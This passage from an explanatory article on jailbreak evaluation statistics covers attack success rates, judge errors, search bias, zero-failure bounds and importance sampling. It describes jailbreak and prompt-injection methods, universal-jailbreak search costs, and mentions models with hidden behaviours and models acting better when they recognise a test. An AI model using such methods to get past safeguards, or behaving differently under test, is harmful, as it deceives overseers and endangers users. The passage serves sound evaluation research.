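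They then ran their own experiment to see how much the sampling settings contributed. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 49 responses under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot ASR also rose more noticeably. The best-of-49 ASR can rise while the one-shot ASR stays the same because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose, as an extreme case, that at a low temperature 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both ASRs are then 0.2. If at a higher temperature every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-shot ASR is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 ASR is almost 1.

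Much of an elaborate attack's apparent success may come from repetition. Chu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, but their baseline was a single response to the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, and the plain requests reached an attack success rate of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so they caution that the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. Some of the requests were harmless, and the 0.83 includes answers to those too.

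Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They used the same Llama model and their 50 AdvBench requests. With one response per request, the ASR was zero under both the judge that looks for refusal phrases and the stricter language-model judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100 percent under the refusal-phrase judge and 50 percent under the language-model judge. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which may explain part of the gap.

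Giving attacks different numbers of tries can also reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that keeps rewording the request with DeepInception, which wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The five-response limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not account for the whole reversal.

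Attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation have even more settings of this kind, such as the number of turns, retries and restarts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues held these settings fixed for five such attacks and found that some lost much of their advantage. They conclude that ASR "partly measures how much search the attacker was allowed to perform".

If researchers store all their responses, they don't have to settle on one N. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact formula for this. If M stored responses to a request include k successes, the probability that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is

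1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, 5 successes among 100 responses give 5 percent for one try and 42 percent for ten. Anyone who has k for each request can calculate the ASR for any N up to M and compare two attacks at the same N.

The result describes an attacker with N tries only if the stored responses are separate attempts. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, all hundred tries for a request sent the same text to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the responses differed only through irregularities in how the server processed requests in batches. The paper recommends also reporting how many of the N responses are distinct.

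In practice, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee one fixed response per prompt, and the variation can be large. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. Responses were identical 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What the judge's errors do to the rate

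So far, the formulas have assumed that the judge is always right. Let a be the true share of successes. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels as successes. For one-shot tests, Chouldechova and colleagues give

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

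Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. If half of all responses are real successes, the expected ASR is 0.455, which is close enough for many purposes. But if a is one in 10,000, the result is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0101

This is about a hundred times the true rate, and only one in 112 responses the judge flags is a real success. The same judge can be adequate for a benchmark where attacks often succeed but useless for estimating the operator's failure rate.

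The tester could try to correct for this by solving the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But she would have to know the FPR very precisely. If she believes it is 0.009 when it is 0.01, her estimate of a will be 0.0012, which is twelve times too high. If she believes it is 0.011, her estimate will be negative. To reduce the standard error of the FPR to 0.0001, which is as large as a itself, people would have to check about a million harmless responses. Having them read everything the judge flags would take less work. Out of a million responses, the judge would flag about 10,000, including 90 of the 100 real successes.

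A judge may make different errors on the two systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems really succeed half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system's answers, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the other's. They also cite a published case in which the ASR was 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the order reversed, and the ASRs were 64 and 36 percent.

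Newer evidence comes from a benchmark by Birhan and colleagues. It covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, and has 25 types of attack, such as malicious instructions in a tool's description. They ran 3,375 trials on nine models and calculated the ASR over trials, so it is a one-shot rate. For most types of attack, a language model had to judge whether the attack had succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 judged the same 1,892 saved records and agreed on 84.2 percent of them.

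| Model under attack | ASR, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASR, judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.1% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% |

The gap between Sonnet and the small Llama model is 40 percentage points with Haiku as the judge and less than 10 with GPT-5.5. Favouritism might explain part of the difference, since each judge gave its own company's models lower attack success rates than the other judge did. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 also gave lower rates than Haiku did to all the models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Llama's rate fell the most.

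In a separate test, Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks on four models both with fixed checks of the logs and with a language-model judge. The average ASR was 76.7 percent with the log checks and 83.3 percent with the judge. Each model had 30 trials, so one trial changes a model's rate by 3.3 points. The gap was larger for an attack in which a malicious tool has a name resembling a legitimate one. The log check gave an ASR of 60 percent for all four models, and the judge gave 100 percent. The log check recorded whether the model used the fake tool, while the judge also considered whether the model trusted the tool's output. Because the two methods define failure differently, more accurate scoring would not make them agree.

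Some attacks in the benchmark succeed whatever the model does. One redirects network traffic to the attacker without any sign visible to the model, and its ASR was 100 percent on all nine models. This attack exploits a real weakness in the system, but a buyer learns nothing about a model from its contribution to that model's average.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

The formula for the expected ASR assumes that the judge sees one response per request. With more responses, the judge is more likely to record at least one false success, as may have happened with Angell and colleagues' 10,000 samples per request. Nguyen and colleagues give this probability for N harmless responses as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the probability that the judge wrongly flags each one, independently of the others. With an f of 1 percent and 392 responses per request, a model that never gave a harmful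 answer could have an ASR of 98 percent.

Some search programs also use the judge's score to choose the next prompt. If a strange wording produces harmless responses that the judge scores as harmful, the program tries similar wordings.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked how many apparent successes are real. They ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also says that fewer responses received higher harm scores, which fits the counts.) The labelers were fairly generous to the attacks, since they counted instructions that wouldn't work as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

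Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. It had the highest ASR on Gemma-3-1B, but dropped to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

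They also tested other automated judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and found them only slightly better than a coin flip. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result doesn't show that these judges are near chance on all responses. But the ASR of a best-of-N attack depends on the flagged responses, so accuracy on them matters more here than overall accuracy.

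### Lucky prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a search tends to overstate how well its best prompt works. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, each with an r(x) of 5 percent, and tries each one 20 times. On average, a prompt succeeds once. But the probability of five or more successes is about 0.26 percent, so two or three of the 1,000 prompts will probably succeed that often. The best prompt will typically show a success rate of 25 percent, five times its true rate. If the tester samples it again, she should expect about 5 percent.

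This selection noise gets worse with more prompts and fewer tries per prompt. When the tester resamples the chosen prompt to estimate its r(x), she has to leave out the samples that led her to choose it.

Prompts differ in r(x), so the top-scoring prompt usually owes its score partly to a higher r(x) and partly to chance. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attack prompts and sent each one 50 times to a second copy of GPT-4o, with a third copy as the judge. Many prompts almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often. The mean of the 384 success rates estimates the one-shot ASR, but with only one try per prompt, some weak prompts would have counted as successes and some strong ones as failures.

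Freenor and colleagues also tested whether this matters for improving attacks. They showed a model pairs of similar prompts, one successful and one not, and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The new instructions worked better when the pairs were chosen using success rates over 50 tries rather than the results of single tries.

After finding that jailbreak prompts from attacks with a published ASR of 80 percent worked in only five of ten attempts, Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They used two judges from Meta's Llama Guard series and counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row.

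Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96 to 80 percent. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. If each of the ten checks had used a new response, randomness in the attacked model should still have lowered the ASR. The judge therefore seems to have scored the same response each time. The 12 to 24 points would then measure how often its verdicts on borderline cases change, not how often jailbreaks fail when someone tries them again. The effect was larger still at a judge temperature of 1. With ten verdicts in a row, the ASR of the attack Crescendo was 86 percent at temperature 0 and 32 percent at temperature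 1.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the stricter rule during the search, so the program accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts. This raised the ASR under the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 points. They caution that the models they tested have relatively little safety training, so the numbers may not apply to commercial systems. Some of the results come from only ten prompts, where one changed verdict shifts the ASR by ten points.

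### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues think that two ASRs can still support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The estimands have to be comparable, which rules out comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate. Each ASR also has to measure its estimand validly, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors don't favour one side. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee that its errors will be even, so they recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

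Birhan and colleagues' benchmark comes close to meeting these conditions. It kept the tools, the surrounding software, the attacks and the limits on each trial the same, and changed only the model. Across all 25 attack types, the ASR ranged from 44.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6 percent for Grok 4.3. On the judged attacks, the gap between these two models was more than 45 points with either judge, so judging error can't easily explain it. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the small Llama model was 9 points with one judge and less than 1 with the other, so it is too unstable to rank the two.

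Controlled comparisons can also show why an attack works. Zhang, Wei and colleagues held the tries and the judge fixed, swapped individual parts of multi-turn attacks, and found that the method of writing the prompts made the most difference. They then combined the best parts of two attacks into a new one, which had a higher ASR than either on 19 of 21 models. A developer can likewise run one attack before and after changing a model to see whether the change made that attack harder.

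Such results rank models or attacks under test conditions. An ASR can estimate a failure rate only if the requests come from actual use. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a list drawn from the harmful prompts that users send to a deployed system. If the tester samples these prompts at random and sends them unchanged, with no adversarial search, the one-shot ASR, corrected for judging errors, estimates the average r(x) for that part of the traffic. Suppose this average is 4 percent and one message in 2,000 is a harmful request. These requests then add 0.04 / 2,000 to F, or 20 failures per million messages.

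## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose the developer retrains the model and the tester searches for toxic-gas prompts again. If she has found nothing after a week, the manager still can't conclude that dangerous answers are now rare, because a search can find nothing while the model fails thousands of times a day.

### Ways to miss a common failure

The tester may be searching the wrong part of the input space. If the developer of the invented model B fixed its one bad suffix, a suffix search on the toxic-gas request would find nothing. The model would still give dangerous answers to some questions about cleaning products, and F would still be one in a thousand.

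Some searches also narrow as they go. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs of an adaptive attacker in which the prompts for a given harmful behaviour lost 37 to 39 percent of their spread by round 12, while the success rate rose above its starting level. Changes in prompt length explain part of the loss. *CART* (2026), another adaptive search, starts with broad coverage and varies its later prompts to avoid repeating wording, but the paper still states that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

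The search's score may not track the failure. A suffix search, for example, may score prompts by how likely the model is to open by agreeing. If the model tends to begin with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, prompts that often cause the failure can score low.

A search may find nothing because its budget was too small. The red team of the UK's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the team had stopped after five hours, it would have had nothing to report about the same model.

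Finally, the search may get stuck at a local optimum, where every change it tries lowers the score even though better prompts exist. Or there may be no path of rising scores to follow, as with the hash function.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often searches miss a solution that exists. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely continuation, which about one in a million random inputs would produce. Then they ran two leading search programs, ARCA and GBDA, on the same problems. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of them and GBDA 3.1 percent. When the programs could change ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6 and 9.5 percent. Trying about three million random inputs would have solved a typical problem with 95 percent probability, a higher success rate than either program achieved.

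The same two programs made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic phrases in at most 8 percent of cases. Carlini and colleagues warned against concluding that Vicuna was robust and conjectured that better searches would succeed. Later that year, Zou and colleagues' suffix search succeeded against Vicuna on nearly every request. The tasks differed, but weak searches were clearly a large part of why the earlier rates were low.

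Defences still look stronger than they are when testers use weak attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the defended model's output. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks.

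### Zero failures in a random sample

Naive sampling means drawing prompts from the distribution of interest and counting the failures. Here, finding nothing does limit the failure rate. If the true rate is F, the probability that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − F)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

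For 520 draws, the bound is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. If F were higher, a clean sample would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, crediting it to Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a 3 percent rate.

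A random sample will almost certainly reveal a common failure if the judge recognises it, even when the tester doesn't know where it occurs or what causes it. Rare failures are easily missed. On the invented service with 8.8 failures per million requests, 520 draws would contain no failure 99.5 percent of the time, and lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 340,000 draws without a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that direct sampling preserves how common each behaviour is but can't resolve very rare ones.

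The bound also requires independent draws. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard, approximate correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2 percent.

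A search chooses each prompt based on how earlier ones scored, so the prompts aren't independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this adaptive bias and says the statistics need correcting for it. The problem arises in fuzzing, where a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. When a fuzzing run finds no crashes, *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the remaining risk from how often new inputs still reach new paths through the code. In its example, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million per input. But this is the chance that the fuzzer's next input reaches a new path, so it doesn't apply to the inputs that users send.

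Testers who sample from real use also have to decide when to stop. They may find a failure, fix it and continue testing. If they check the results repeatedly as they go, a bound that assumes a fixed sample size is no longer valid. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen yet. They can check this bound after every session.

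Their method works like a betting game. To test whether this probability could be as high as u, a gambler starts with one dollar and multiplies it after each session by

1 + λ(u − Y)

where Y is 1 if the session contained a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true probability is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the probability is below u. With λ = 1 and no failures, the gambler has (1 + u)^n dollars after n sessions, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/n, the same as the surgeons' rule. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times, which makes the bound somewhat looser but lets it follow a probability that falls as testers discover more kinds of failure. On records of real coding-agent sessions,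 it was tighter than bounds based on the Good–Turing estimator, the classic method for this problem.

### From the test set to the service

These bounds apply only to the distribution the tester sampled. If she draws 520 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests and sees no failures, she has bounded the failure rate on prompts from that benchmark. The model may still give dangerous advice about cleaning products, even if it refuses everything that sounds criminal.

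*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test puts no bound on the deployment failure rate, F, without a further assumption. If all the failures lie in a set of prompts that the test almost never draws from but that makes up almost all of the traffic, the test will probably find no failures even though F can be close to one.

Real benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

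If no prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test, F is at most c times the failure rate on the test distribution. With c = 10, the bound from 520 prompts that produced no failures rises from 0.57 to 5.7 percent. But if users send even one prompt that the test could never have drawn, no value of c is large enough. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) addresses the same problem for ordinary software. Its formulas combine random tests with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure rate.

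### How far a clean test should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't show how much more confident the manager should be after a clean test. Kaur answers this by comparing two possibilities: the model is unsafe, with failure rate p₁, or acceptable, with a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The manager multiplies his odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The table assumes that he starts at even odds, the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, and the test has 520 independent prompts.

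| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes with no failures | Likelihood ratio Λ | Probability of "unsafe" after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59.4 percent chance of passing the 520-prompt test without a failure, so a pass should barely change the manager's mind. He would need 4,602 clean prompts to cut the odds of that failure rate tenfold, and 46,049 to do the same for a rate of one in 10,000. For failures as common as one in a hundred, 520 prompts are plenty. Kaur concludes that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether go too far.

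Finding only one failure can be reassuring when the suspected failure rate is high. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in a hundred, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts, while the acceptable model should fail between two and three times. A single failure is therefore evidence that the model is the acceptable one, though weaker evidence than no failures would be.

### Failed campaigns as evidence

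Kaur extends the formula to adaptive attacks. Let e₁ be the probability that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and e₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, they provide

n · |log₂[(1 − e₁) / (1 − e₀)]| bits

of evidence that the model is acceptable. Each bit halves the odds that it is unsafe.

With e₁ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits, which divides the odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. With e₁ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits. If both probabilities are 0.9, failed campaigns give no evidence, because a campaign is equally likely to fail against either model. A high attack success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a failed attack informative.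 These values of e₁ and e₀ are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them for any real procedure.

The number of trials in the formula is the number of campaigns, not prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the last response, has run one trial. Suppose half of all approaches never work on a certain model, and each prompt using one of the others succeeds 5 percent of the time. The average success rate per prompt is 2.5 percent, so a hundred prompts with independently chosen approaches would all fail about 8 percent of the time. But an expert who picks one approach at random and stays with it will see a hundred failures about 50 percent of the time. Counting her prompts as separate trials therefore makes that result look much less likely than it is. A second trial requires a new campaign, with a different operator or random seed, that uses nothing learned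 in the first.

To estimate e₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the problem they are looking for. Carlini and colleagues' GPT-2 problems are positive controls for search programs because they are known to have solutions. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of them, and no program can find a solution that doesn't exist, so e₀ is zero. By Kaur's formula, one failed ARCA run on such a problem gives 0.17 bits of evidence that there is no solution, which would lower a 50 percent belief that a solution exists to about 47 percent.

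Researchers also build controls by deliberately training a problem into a model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours and varies how strongly they resist direct questioning, because any auditing method would look good on a model that discloses its hidden behaviour when asked. It cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. That suggests an e₁ of 0.75, but with only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.99. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, e₁ measured on a control may also be too high for the model under test. Estimating e₀ is even harder, because testers need a model they already know is acceptable.

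The choice of control also determines what a failed search is evidence about. If a suffix search succeeded against 90 percent of models with a bad suffix, its failure would be good evidence that the tested model has no such suffix. Models like B with the suffix fixed fail on ordinary cleaning questions, but the search would succeed against them no more often than against safe models. In this comparison e₁ equals e₀, so the failed search provides no evidence about F.

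### A filter that became harder to fool

One early experiment measured both search effort and failures on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a language model that continues stories. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors rewrote stories until the classifier accepted one with an injury, and the researchers retrained it on these examples.

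The retrained classifier was harder to fool. With a tool that suggested changes, the contractors needed 26 minutes per successful example instead of 13. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes instead of 20. Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had selected for injuries. An injury occurred in 2,447 of them, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those.

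The search effort doubled with no visible change in the failure rate. The comparison is too coarse to show that the rate stayed the same, since counts of two and three are compatible with a rate that halved or doubled. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring very reliable classifiers by random sampling is expensive. Still, the snippets do not support taking the doubled search time as proof that failures had halved.

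The gain in difficulty was also less general than it looked. After publication, a team member used the tool and, in about 40 minutes, wrote a far more blatant injury that the final classifier accepted. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. The 2026 study of prompt-injection defences found that adversarial training is still brittle in newer models when the training examples cover too few attack strategies.

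### Difficulty for a particular attacker

A thorough search that fails does show that the model is hard to break with that kind of attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore measures the effort needed to break a model. For certain malicious requests, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months apart. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

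The difficulty of jailbreaking a model depends on what the attacker wants. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to get one model to answer a narrow class of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A developer who reported five hours as the overall strength of the model's safeguards would overstate the time needed for those other categories by a factor of about 30.

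The research organisation FAR.AI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

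Timm and colleagues drew the candidates at random, so the zero-failure bound applies, but to attacks rather than user traffic. If the draws were independent, zero in 1,000 means that at most 0.3 percent of the attacks this method generates are universal. The method can generate over 100 million different attacks, so if each is equally likely to be drawn, about 300,000 of them could still be universal. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI uses the null result to estimate that an attacker with its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, but cautions that this "is not a certificate of safety."

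This minimum applies to an attacker who combines techniques blindly. When experts chose the combinations, 500 candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, which is 12 times the blind success rate for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. The experts found none for the other two models, which makes the null result more convincing. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and the minimum might be much lower for an attacker who uses those.

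Testers can estimate how hard it is to make a model fail by repeating whole campaigns. If ten teams with similar skills each attack a model independently for a week and none succeeds, the zero-failure bound with n = 10 is 26 percent, so the next such team has at most about a one-in-four chance of succeeding. The tester's week of searching was a single campaign, so n = 1 and the bound is 95 percent. Another tester as good as her might still be very likely to find a toxic-gas prompt next week.

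## Turning a search into a probability estimate

A search can yield a failure rate if the tester changes how her program picks prompts and what it records. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which covers tests of machines controlled by software, lists three separate tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that the system fails. Importance sampling lets a tester use the results of a search to estimate that probability. She draws prompts from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference between how often she draws each prompt and how often users send it.

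### The importance sampling identity

The failure rate is F = Σ p(x) · r(x). Let q(x) be the probability of prompt x under some other distribution, called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

F = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over prompts from q instead of D. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. To estimate this average, the tester draws n prompts from q and samples one response to each. She sets y to 1 if the judge labels the response a failure and to 0 otherwise. Her estimate is

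F ≈ (1/n) · Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · y, summed over the n draws

If q makes a prompt a thousand times more common than it is in use, each failure on that prompt counts a thousandth as much. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so if the tester repeated the procedure many times, her estimates would average out to F. If she sets q equal to p, every weight is 1 and the procedure is naive sampling.

This works for almost any q. The one formal condition is that q may be zero only where failures have no probability in the original distribution (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*). The same paper describes the ideal q, which is the original distribution restricted to failures. For a model at temperature 0, every prompt drawn from this q fails and has a weight of exactly F, so a single draw gives the right answer. But nobody can construct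 this q without already knowing F and where all the failures are. In practice, testers try to approximate it, and a search can help by locating some of the failures.

### What the program has to record

To use the formula, the tester needs to draw prompts at random from q and calculate q(x), the probability that her program produces prompt x, for each one. She also needs to know p(x) for each prompt she draws, and q(x) must be above zero for every prompt that could arrive and cause a failure. She has to count every draw in n, including the prompts that produced harmless responses.

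Zou and colleagues' suffix search meets none of these requirements. It picks the replacements it tries partly at random, then always moves to the best one in the batch. The probability that it ends on a particular suffix is a sum over all the routes that lead there, which nobody can calculate. Its objective leaves out p(x). Every prompt it tries starts with the same harmful request, so q(x) is zero for any prompt that starts with a different request. It returns only its best prompt and drops the thousands of worse ones.

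A program can learn from earlier draws and still meet the requirements. If it changes q after each batch, the tester weights each prompt using the q from which the program drew it. The expected value of each weighted draw is still F, regardless of earlier draws. Adaptive choice of prompts invalidates the simple bound for a test with zero failures, but it does not bias this estimate as long as the program records its probabilities.

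Wu and Hilton conclude that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the weights. A language model that writes attack prompts comes fairly close to meeting this condition. The tester can find q(x) by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token, but she still has to get p(x) from another source. A human red-teamer can't say how likely he was to type a particular sentence, so his successes can't be weighted.

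### One region found and another missed

Suppose users send a prompt from some set, region A, once in a million requests, and the model fails on half of these. If it never fails elsewhere, F is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The tester's search has found region A, so she builds a q that draws from A half the time and keeps the relative frequencies of the prompts inside A as they are in D. Each prompt in A then has a weight of

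10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

In 1,000 draws, about 500 prompts come from A and about 250 of them fail. The raw failure rate is 25 percent, which reflects her choice of q and says nothing about use. With the weights, the estimate is

(1/1,000) · 250 · 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This estimate is correct, with a standard error of about 5.5 percent. Naive sampling would need about 670 million prompts to be as precise. If the tester had kept only the 250 failures and divided by 250, she would have got 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is four times too high.

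There could also be a region B that her search never found, where the model always fails. If users send a prompt from B once in 10,000 requests, the true failure rate is 1.005 × 10⁻⁴. Her q gives B a probability of 10⁻⁷, because she built it around prompts like those in A, so 1,000 draws from q have only a one in 10,000 chance of including a prompt from B. Almost every time, she gets the same sample as before and the same estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 200 times too low.

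The formula is still correct on average. A prompt from B has a weight of 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁷ = 1,000, so a run that includes one gives an estimate of about 1, as if every request failed. One run in 10,000 does this and the rest give 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimates average out to the true rate even though every individual one is far from it.

The sample contains no sign of the error. The tester would still calculate a standard error of 5.5 percent, because she can only use the weights she has seen. The true standard deviation of her estimate is about 0.01, more than 300,000 times larger. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that variance calculated from the sample is inherently unreliable for judging whether an estimate has settled. Another common check is whether the weights of all draws, including the harmless ones, average about 1. Without region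 B they average 0.9999, but with 1,000 draws this average varies by about 0.03 from run to run, so the check can't detect a shortfall that small.

Her estimate does support a lower bound. It is never negative and averages F across runs, so at most one run in 20 can give an estimate of 20 times F or more. She can say with 95 percent confidence that F is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, whatever failures her search missed. The estimate doesn't support a matching upper bound, which the manager deciding on a release probably cares about more.

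### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the tester needs roughly e^L draws, where L is the average of log(weight/F) over failures in the proportions in which they occur in use. This gives an order of magnitude, and holds when the logarithms cluster around their average. With naive sampling every weight is 1, so the formula gives 1/F, as expected.

| | Only region A fails | Regions A and B both fail |
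|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Usual estimate from 1,000 draws from q | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Draws needed with q | about 4 | about 9 million |
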